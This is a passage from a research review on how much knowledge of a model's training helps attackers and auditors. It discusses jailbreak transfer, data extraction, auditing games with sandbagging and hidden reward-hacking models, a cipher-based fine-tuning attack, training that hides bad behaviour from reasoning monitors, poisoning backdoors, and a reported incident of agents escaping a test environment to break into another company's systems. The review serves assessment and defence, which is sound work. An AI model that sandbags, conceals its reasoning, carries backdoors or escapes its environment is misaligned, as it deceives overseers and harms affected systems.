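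Yang and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that exact settings matter less than the method and the base model. They trained the defences on fewer processors than the inventors used and with different numerical precision. They also applied Llama's settings to Qwen without adjusting them, and SecAlign still cut the ordinary attack's success rate on Qwen from 98% to 32%. Their attack text later worked on Meta's model despite the differences between the two defences. A proper test would compare two attackers who differed only in whether they knew the settings.

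**Base model.** The evidence here is better and covers a common situation, in which a company fine-tunes a public model on private data and offers the result as a service. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has the public model and knows the company started from it. The attacker knows nothing about the fine-tuning data, method or settings, and can't test anything on the company's model before the attack.

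Tan and colleagues searched for jailbreaks on several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on models descended from the one used in the search than on models with a different origin. The researchers count a jailbreak as transferred only if it works on both models:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{\text{base}}(x_i)\,J_{\text{tuned}}(x_i)$$

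Here TSR is the transfer success rate, $N$ is the number of prompts $x_i$, and each $J$ equals 1 if that model gives a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. The rate can't exceed the attack's success rate on the base model, so a low rate could mean either that fine-tuning removed the weakness or that the attack rarely worked on the base model.

They also trained a simple classifier that could predict, from the base model's internal values, which jailbreaks would carry over to the fine-tuned models. This suggests that the fine-tuned models inherited weaknesses from the base. An attack guided by such predictions carried over more often. The same idea led to a defence that a company building on a public model can use against inherited weaknesses.

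*Misrouter* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts to process each piece of text. Its attacks transferred better to fine-tuned versions of the model used to find them than to unrelated models.

Both papers mainly concern fine-tuning for a new task or subject, which, unlike defensive training, isn't meant to remove the weaknesses the attacks exploit. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, texts from the first few copies of the model in SecAlign's defensive training had only a mild effect on the finished model's attention. An attack found on the base model may therefore survive a company's customer-service training but fail after SecAlign. An attacker who knows the base model can still blend it with the finished model if they have the finished parameters, or choose a suitable stand-in if they don't. When the base model is public, its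 name may be the most useful detail in the recipe.

Filters and other safeguards around a model make it harder to attack, but McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) show in *STACK* that an attacker can sometimes defeat them in stages, even without access to the target system.

### Whether a recipe stays secret

Parts of many recipes are public from the start. SecAlign and SecAlign++ are openly available, so a developer that uses either can't treat the method as a secret. The developers of OLMo 2 published its full training mixture and training details. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its fine-tuning used 939,000 examples for supervised training, 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. Anyone who builds on OLMo 2 with few changes has a mostly public recipe.

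A company that declines to name its base model may not keep it secret for long. *Misrouter* cites earlier work on fingerprinting, which uses a service's behaviour to help identify the model behind it. An attacker who identifies the base model can then download it and search for attacks on it. Leaving the name out of public documents might therefore give the hiring company little protection, and recruiters would lose information they could use to check its security claims.

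The training data can also leak from a finished model. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. Because developers usually introduce this formatting during fine-tuning, the researchers suspected it would lead the model to produce fine-tuning examples. They generated a million samples and compared each with the published data, using a second model to check whether two passages mean the same thing. They also tested a model trained with reinforcement learning.

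Many of the samples were very close to real training examples. In one, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked answer but changed all four wrong options. Comparing the characters gave a similarity of about 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for counting a passage as memorised, while comparing the meaning gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that counting only close wording matches would miss at least nine-tenths of the data an attacker could extract this way.

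Barbero and colleagues also used generated examples to train a base model, which recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A competitor might therefore copy much of the value of a private dataset without stealing any files. The benefit to someone attacking a defence is less clear. Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" to include mathematics and reasoning as well as safety, and recovering arithmetic questions wouldn't reveal which planted instructions a defence was trained on.

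Their method doesn't work directly on closed models, because users normally can't control the formatting. But a closed model's training data might still leak indirectly. Companies often train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Barbero and colleagues argue that those outputs probably include some of the stronger model's own training examples. The smaller model's developer may therefore train on private data without recognising it. Checking how much had leaked would require the original dataset, so an outsider who extracts examples from a model with private data can't easily tell which are real.

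Exact training settings may be the hardest part of the recipe to recover from outside, since a user can see a model's answers but not its learning rate. They may also be the part an attacker needs least. Even if a developer keeps every real checkpoint secret, an attacker can estimate replacements from two public models.

These findings show which parts of a recipe outsiders can recover, but not how long recovery usually takes. An extraction experiment on a model with published data doesn't help predict when a former employee will describe a closed model's training to a competitor. A developer that wants credit for keeping its recipe secret for the four years of a certificate would need other evidence, such as how many people know the recipe and how often its past recipes have leaked.

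## How much knowing the training helps an assessor

A training detail that helps an attacker break a model may also help an assessor find the weakness before release. But an attacker needs only one text that works and can tell when they have found it, while an assessor has to judge the whole model and must often decide how reassuring it is to have found nothing.

### The argument against black-box audits

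*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the debate over auditors' access its present form by arguing that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. At the time, developers who let outsiders test their leading models usually gave them little more than this. Queries can reveal a failure but can't show that none exists, and the auditor's choice of queries biases the result.

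With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, or fine-tune the model to see whether abilities that its developer tried to remove come back. They can also study the model's activations, the values it computes while producing an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. An auditor limited to queries could only compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals, but one with white-box access could also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the activations. If the classifier failed, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

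Casper and colleagues put knowledge of the training in a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access. It covers the methods, code, data, settings and documentation, and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor can have this information without the model's weights (its parameters), or the reverse. They expect this information to help auditors design tests, notice likely problems and trace faults to their source. For example, an auditor who knew that an unrepresentative group had produced the training data could look for that group's biases. An auditor who wants to fine-tune the model could also reuse the developer's code and settings, which may have taken weeks to get right.

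When a developer has tried to repair a flaw, Casper and colleagues think an auditor can judge the repair better with the fine-tuning data and the model's weights from before and after. For SecAlign, those weights would be the undefended and defended models, which were all Yang and colleagues needed to break the defence.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It calls black-box access the necessary minimum and points out that such access carries less risk than deeper access, works with any kind of model, and produces results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. On this view, the open question is which audits need deeper access. Casper and colleagues don't settle that question, because they draw on research into attacks and interpretability and don't compare auditors who knew about the training with equally skilled auditors who didn't.

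### Auditing games

Researchers have since tried to measure how much access helps by running auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team looks for it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores for its answers without doing what the scoring was meant to reward. The organisers had also trained the model to conceal this objective.

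*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth had neither and could only send the model prompts and receive its answers through an API. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as evidence that access matters.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams are very few. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the API. The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the successful teams had both.

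The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, deliberately doing badly on tests of ability unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team had the weights of all five but knew nothing about their training.

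In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internals. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer made its scores jump, which revealed the sandbagging. The team also correctly cleared one honest model but became less sure about Oak, the other sandbagger, and ended with two models classified correctly.

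White-box access was therefore not enough for this team in the time it had. Taylor and colleagues didn't run the game again with a team that knew the training history, so they didn't measure what that knowledge would have added. But their rules suggest it would have helped. They barred the blue team from working out which original model each of the five came from, because the team could then have compared each model's performance with its original's.

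Cedar came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and the red team had trained it to imitate one with 8 billion. An auditor who knew its origin would have wondered why it had become so much worse. Yew, an honest model, was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, and would probably have changed its mind if it had known where Yew came from.

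This benefit depends on the training history being true. The red team represented a developer trying to fool its evaluators, and such a developer could describe Cedar as a small model.

### What the fine-tuning data added

The most direct test of whether seeing the training data helps an assessor comes from fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads a dataset, the company trains a copy of its model on it, and the customer gets access to the result. Some customers use these services to remove the model's safeguards, using data in which each example looks harmless on its own. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent to catch these customers before the company deploys the model.

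The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, examined eight models produced by known attacks and five produced by benign fine-tuning, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10. It was never given the models' weights. The researchers repeated every audit 20 times with each set of tools and measured how many attacks the agent caught at a given rate of false alarms.

| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
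|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, training data and the standard requests | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Questions, training data and requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

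The detection rates at 5% false alarms are more reliable than those at 1%, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of innocent models. A 1% rate means a single false alarm, so one unusual audit can change the result a great deal. Without Python, for example, the full set of tools caught only 4.2% of attacks at the 1% rate but 59.5% at the 5% rate. Giving the training data to an agent that could already question both models raised detection from 6.9% to 40.4% at the 5% rate.

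The training data helped mainly by showing the agent what to test. In one attack, the customer had taught the model a cipher. The model would behave like any other if asked in plain English how to make a bomb. The agent learned the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the same question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave harmful instructions. An auditor without the data could have asked thousands of plain-English questions without finding the problem.

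The agent did less well when the data contained no visible clue. It had the most trouble with a model trained on lists of numbers that another, badly behaved model had produced. Training on the numbers passed on some of the bad behaviour, although nothing in them looked harmful. The agent also tended to miss harmful examples when they made up only 1% of a dataset, until Egler and colleagues gave it summaries of the whole file.

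An outside assessor of a commercial model would probably gain less than this agent did. The company offering the fine-tuning service knows that the dataset is genuine because it did the training itself, whereas an outsider has to trust the developer. The datasets also contained the whole attack. A frontier developer's training data is much larger, and a fault in the model may come from how training stages interact or how graders score answers, which nobody could discover by reading examples.

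### Access to the weights alone

Other recent experiments have varied access to a model's internals without providing any training details. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each probe's size, how much of the model it could access and how many queries it could make.

Access made little difference in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, because this depends on the classifier's outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. It mattered much more in detecting a developer that had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. A probe that saw only the reported yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing.

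For the third task, the probes had to detect lies told by four open language models. Goyal and colleagues scored them by the probability that a probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the model's hidden layers. They averaged 0.92 with only 100 examples and access to one hidden layer, and access to more layers added almost nothing.

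But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most examples, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie, more access made them worse. An assessor who knew what kinds of dishonesty a model's training might have encouraged could perhaps build a better detector, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test this. They list training data and internal documentation among the resources that later studies could add.

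Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many text fragments for the investigated model to continue. That tool needed no access to the investigated model's internals. Tools that read or changed the internals helped the agent on some models and made it slightly worse on others.

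These results count against assuming that deeper access always makes a better audit. They don't show that auditors can do without training details, because Sheshadri and colleagues withheld those from the agent in every run. The experiments so far differ in what they changed:

| Experiment | Weights or internals | Training details | Effect of training details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game | Given to some teams | Given to the same teams | Can't be separated from the effect of the weights |
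| Taylor and colleagues | Given throughout | Withheld throughout | Not measured |
| Egler and colleagues | Withheld throughout | Data given in some audits | Large improvement in detection |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Given with some tools | Withheld throughout | Not measured |
| Goyal and colleagues | Varied by level | Not provided | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues' SecAlign tests | Finished weights given throughout | Checkpoints given in some tests | Large increase in attack success |

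Only two studies, one by Egler and colleagues and one by Yang and colleagues, varied access to the training details while keeping other access much the same. Both found large gains, but in favourable conditions. Egler and colleagues' data contained the attack itself, and Yang and colleagues worked with small models and short defensive stages. Nobody seems to have given two equally skilled teams the same frontier model and told only one of them how the developer trained it.

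### Results that depend on a training fact

Some facts about training matter even if they don't help an assessor find anything, because they change what a result means. The clearest example concerns a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Assessors and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, gave models clues and checked whether their reasoning showed that they had used the clues. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use.

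This makes clean reasoning reassuring, at least for tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. But suppose an automated grader read the reasoning during reinforcement learning and gave lower scores when it detected a plan to cheat. The model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without writing about it. An assessor who later read the reasoning would see no sign of cheating in either case.

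A simple calculation shows how much depends on the training. Let $h$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has a hidden bad behaviour, and $d$ the probability that the test would reveal it. If the test never accuses an innocent model, the probability that the behaviour is there after a clean result is

$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d)+(1-h)}$$

Suppose $h$ is 50%. If reading the reasoning would reveal the behaviour 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 5%. If training on the reasoning had cut that detection rate to 40%, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 38%. These detection rates are invented, but Sheshadri and colleagues measured real ones. Averaged across tools, their agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the group of models that was easiest to audit and in 22% on the hardest group. If $h$ is again 50%, an audit that found nothing would lower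 the probability to about 33% for a model in the easiest group and 44% for one in the hardest.

The two groups differed only in their training. The easy models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the hard ones from sample conversations. Both groups had further training not to confess, and a more effective method made the hard group more secretive. An assessor who didn't know which method a developer had used couldn't tell how reassuring it was to find nothing.

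Measure 7.3 of the EU's Code of Practice covers this problem. Under it, providers are to report the limitations of their safety measures, for example when training on bad behaviour makes later instances harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues produced this effect by searching for prompts that made a model admit its hidden behaviour, then training it to respond to such prompts without admitting anything. Confessions became far rarer, but the models kept the behaviour. A developer might do something similar by accident if it trained a model on every failure its testers found. If the developer noticed the effect and reported it, the AI Office would have reason to distrust later tests of the same kind.

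Whether a model reasons in visible text already matters to regulators. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. According to The Next Web, developers file this information with the AI Office under the Code.

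### Assurances about training

The simplest way for an assessor to learn whether graders saw a model's reasoning is to ask the developer. METR sought assurances about training for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the published report omitted the specific wording and some details of this "assurance checklist", along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that none of the omissions affected the conclusions. Without the wording, readers can't tell exactly what OpenAI promised. For example, "we did not train on the reasoning" and "we are not aware of having trained on the reasoning" would give them different amounts of confidence.

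Published descriptions of training are often too general to show whether the graders could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety, that reinforcement learning taught the model to think before answering, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. That description would be equally true in either case.

OpenAI's experience shows that an honest assurance can also be wrong. The company aims to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that automated graders had access to that reasoning in some of the training of recent models. Its investigation made it less worried about these incidents, although it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. An assessor who had relied on the policy before the discovery would have had a false picture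 of the training.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine its analysis. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the company's conclusions. Redwood discussed the matter with OpenAI's staff while preparing the review. An outside review is better than an unsupported assurance because a critic can point out gaps in the evidence, but reviewing a company's analysis is not the same as independently inspecting the training run.

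An assessor could instead measure whether the model's reasoning is informative, however the developer trained the model. OpenAI has built a set of tests for this and added the results to system cards it had already published for several models, including o3 and GPT-5. It has released datasets and code so that other developers can run the tests, though some tests rely on private or restricted data. The tests could reveal damage that the developer didn't know it had caused. They are less useful if the training suppressed signs of a kind of misbehaviour they don't cover, so an assessor would still want to know what the graders had seen and rewarded.

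Records made during training would be better evidence. If a developer kept samples of exactly what it sent to its graders, an assessor could check whether the samples included the model's reasoning. The deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would include access to such logs.

### Being steered, and running out of time

Information from a developer can also direct an assessor's attention to the wrong place. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this effect with information from another auditing tool, not a developer, when they gave AI agents summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated program that tests models for misconduct. Agents with the summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents without them, and about half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

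The summaries helped the agent find some behaviours but made others harder to find. It identified models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Overall, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. A developer's account of its training could have the same effect even if every statement in it were true. If the account described a defence against prompt injection at length and mentioned another fine-tuning stage in one line, an assessor short of time would probably test the defence.

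A dishonest party could do this deliberately. Egler and colleagues warn that a customer could add training examples meant to distract the auditing agent or to tell it that the dataset is harmless. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. An assessor can reduce the risk by running some tests before reading the developer's account and others afterwards. This takes longer but also shows which findings came from the account.

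The developer can also limit an assessment through its terms. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

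The terms were also restrictive when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account. Readers therefore have to trust that OpenAI didn't change the findings, though the terms don't imply that it did.

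Even genuine and complete information takes time and skill to use. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had a method that would probably have caught Oak, but they ran out of time before trying it on the test Oak was failing on purpose. Training Oak on a single example would have raised its score on that test by about 35 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for making the model continue a piece of text, the agent never used it.

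More effort can recover some of the lost value. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each model separately and an eleventh review their work. The agents could only read the training data and question the models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 55.8% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for a single agent. The single agent had access to the same information, so the improvement came from studying it more thoroughly.

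Regulators may find it harder to hire people who can interpret training details than to obtain the details. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to change how it recruits, because few people have the necessary skills and many of those willing to work in government would otherwise go to bodies such as the UK institute. A notified body assessing a biometric system would need some of the same specialists to recognise that a line about preference training was a reason to ask for checkpoints.

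## How fine-tuning stages change the tests that are needed

An assessor should ask about other training stages besides preference training. Each stage involves different data and people, so each gives different attackers an opportunity. For example, a jailbreak test shows whether a user can get past a model's refusals, but it will usually miss a backdoor planted in the pre-training data, because the backdoor has no effect until the input contains its trigger.

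| Stage | Who controls it | What an attacker could tamper with | What the attacker has to know | Tests that address it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The developer, though strangers write most of the text | Web pages that the developer may collect | Which sites the developer uses, and roughly when it copies them | Search the data for planted text and the model for triggers |
| Instruction tuning | The developer, its contractors and contributors to public datasets | Example requests and answers | What kind of example the developer accepts | Trace the examples to their source, then search for triggers again |
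| Preference training | The developer and the people who rank answers | The rankings, or the reward model that learns from them | What the rankers see, and how the developer checks their work | Have other people rank a sample, and test the reward model separately |
| Safety fine-tuning | The developer | The examples of refusals and resisted attacks | Which requests or planted instructions the examples leave out | Jailbreaks and prompt injections, using checkpoints where possible |
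| A customer's fine-tuning | The customer, who may be the attacker | The customer's data, or the model's safeguards | The customer's data sources in the first case, and very little in the second | Repeat the earlier tests, and fine-tune the model as an attacker would |

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison pre-training data by publishing web pages and waiting for a developer to collect them. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which made the attack look harder as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the attack takes nearly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with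 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The poisoning attack worked with 250 planted documents at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or word fragments), out of 260 billion in the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens. A threat model for poisoning should therefore give the number of documents an attacker could plant, because a percentage makes the attack look less practical than it is.

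Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. Their models were also much smaller than today's leading models. But the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so an assessor who sees only the finished model is unlikely to notice the poisoning. An assessor with the training data could at least search it for repeated odd phrases.

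It is less clear whether later training removes a backdoor. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pre-training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic instruction and safety training, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. One of the studies they cite found that gibberish backdoors survived two kinds of fine-tuning, but its larger models were trained on less text than usual for their size. Another found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but its researchers hadn't planted them during pre-training.

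In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write software and found that a backdoor already present in a downloaded model can stay active through the developer's own supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that follows. An attacker can also prepare the model before release so that the backdoor lasts longer. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that its own harmless fine-tuning will clean a model from an unknown source.

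*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a test that assessors could adapt, in which a model with a planted backdoor is fine-tuned on clean examples of the same task and then on programming and mathematics. A real assessor doesn't know the trigger, but a developer could get round this by planting a harmless backdoor of its own in a trial run and checking whether it survives each later stage. If it does, the developer can't rely on those stages to remove somebody else's backdoor.

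Poisoning also works during fine-tuning, when the datasets are smaller and more of the examples come from paid contractors. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included some examples in which a trigger led to a harmful answer. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so it would have passed an ordinary test of its refusals. Souly and colleagues point out that nobody has studied closely how easily an attacker could get a job with such a contractor.

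Training data for AI agents has another weakness. Developers often collect it by recording an agent as it browses websites or uses software, so an attacker can poison the data by leaving material where the agent will find it. In an experiment described by Li and colleagues, altering a tiny fraction of the recordings planted a backdoor and also improved the agent's performance on its tasks, so a developer who judged the data by the agent's scores would have thought it was good. Common safety tools classified every poisoned example as harmless.

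There is less evidence on preference data. Souly and colleagues cite attacks on the rankings from which a reward model learns, but the studies they review didn't vary the amount of clean data, so there is no figure comparable to the 250 documents. The reward model should have its own test because one corrupted preference can affect many of the answers it scores. Developers seldom release it, so an assessor must learn from the training description that it exists before examining it.

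Most security tests, including the SecAlign tests with checkpoints, examine the safety fine-tuning stage. If a developer trains the model further after the test, for example to improve its programming, the result applies to a version that nobody will use. Li and colleagues also paired attacks and defences from different points in fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one point rarely stopped attacks from another. An assessor therefore needs to know the order of the stages and where in that order each test took place.

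### Attackers who add a stage

Once a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can train it further. A short fine-tuning run is usually enough to remove ordinary refusals, and customers of a closed model can sometimes do the same through a fine-tuning service. Li and colleagues describe an attack that weakened the safeguards of ten open and closed models with only ten harmless question-and-answer pairs.

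Researchers have responded with safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-examines two of them, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

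Qi and colleagues began with the RepNoise and TAR inventors' own models, code and settings. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the training examples and run each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. For TAR, they reran three attacks meant to restore knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with multiple-choice questions. The protected model initially scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give. TAR's inventors had reported that two of the attacks failed and the third reached about 45%. For each attack, the best of Qi and colleagues' five runs exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

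The originally reported results fell within the range of the new ones, so the inventors may have been lucky. If each run has a 30% chance of success, for example, at least one of five runs will succeed about 83% of the time, and an attacker can keep the successful model and delete the others.

Other small changes mattered too. Attacks worked more reliably with a widely used training program than with the inventors' own. An early version of TAR's score rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the whole answer. TAR's inventors tested 28 "adversaries", but in the biology tests 20 of these were the same kind of attack on the same data with different settings. Their main result was an average, which understates the danger because an attacker will use whichever version works best.

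Qi and colleagues also found evidence that neither safeguard had removed the information it was supposed to remove. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. They argue that training on unrelated material shouldn't bring back knowledge that a model has really lost. When a developer says it has made a model forget something, an assessor can fine-tune the model on unrelated material and check whether the knowledge returns.

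### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that people might misuse from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of terms to select documents for removal, and in one version they used a small classifier to recheck some of them. The strongest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and didn't noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

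The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this was more than ten times what safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. Unrelated fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, so the filtered models passed the check that RepNoise and TAR failed.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at rental prices of a few dollars an hour per processor. The result is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but that budget is tiny by the standards of Zhang's profiles, whose lowest financial tier extends to $1,000. The result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker spent a hundred times as much.

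Attackers could also get around filtering without any training, because the models could use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, reduced this problem, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the text may not need the model's help to use it. This is reassuring for simple questions, but less so if a model can explain or combine papers that its user doesn't understand.

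Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model, so it is poorly suited to problems that don't stem from what the model knows. For example, a model has to follow instructions to be useful, and removing subjects from its training data would not teach it to ignore an instruction hidden in a CV. The description of the training matters because the choice of test depends on the method the developer used. If the developer filtered the data, an assessor should try supplying the missing information. If the developer trained the model to suppress knowledge it already had, the assessor should first try to recover that knowledge with unrelated fine-tuning.

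### Attacks cheaper than fine-tuning

A developer that worries only about fine-tuning may overlook easier ways of defeating a safeguard. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, tested defences designed to persist after hostile fine-tuning. Two attacks that need little computing and no further training raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report almost the same range. They also propose an addition to existing defences that lowers the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%, which would still leave the defences very weak in the worst cases.

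The attacks were already well known, but nobody had tried them systematically on these defences. Their success suggests that the harmful knowledge was still in the models and that the defences mainly made one route to it harder. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the related argument that people who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its parameters, since they can alter the prompt or the values the model computes internally with much less effort. A test that allows 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can therefore seem severe but leave out the methods a sensible attacker would try first.

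### What a claim of durability should state

Qi and colleagues compare these claims with the ratings for household safes. A "TL-15" rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that a better-equipped burglar might get in. A claim about a language model should similarly state the attacker's data, computing power and number of attempts, and the kinds of attack allowed.

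A more useful description of the filtered models than "resistant to tampering" might be that they withstood four fine-tuning runs on about 300 million tokens of biology text, taking about 17 hours on two named processors, but failed when the attacker also put relevant text in the prompt. Readers could then see that four runs are few, given what Qi and colleagues found with five.

The time at which a safeguard fails matters as well. Most tests measure a model before and after fine-tuning, so a safeguard that collapses after 50 steps looks the same as one that lasts for 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose measuring the model throughout and calculating

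$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

TRI stands for "tamper resistance integral", $t$ is the fine-tuning step and $T$ is the last one. Safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on general tests. Multiplying them keeps a model from scoring well just because it has become useless.

An assessor should look at both parts of the score, safety and capability, because a developer that published only the safety score could make a broken model look secure. A Llama model protected by TAR had an average safety score of 0.917 but a capability score of 0.144, which put it last of the eleven models tested. Its safety score means that it answered only about 8% of the dangerous questions correctly. Guessing on questions with four options would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer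 properly, which doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge.

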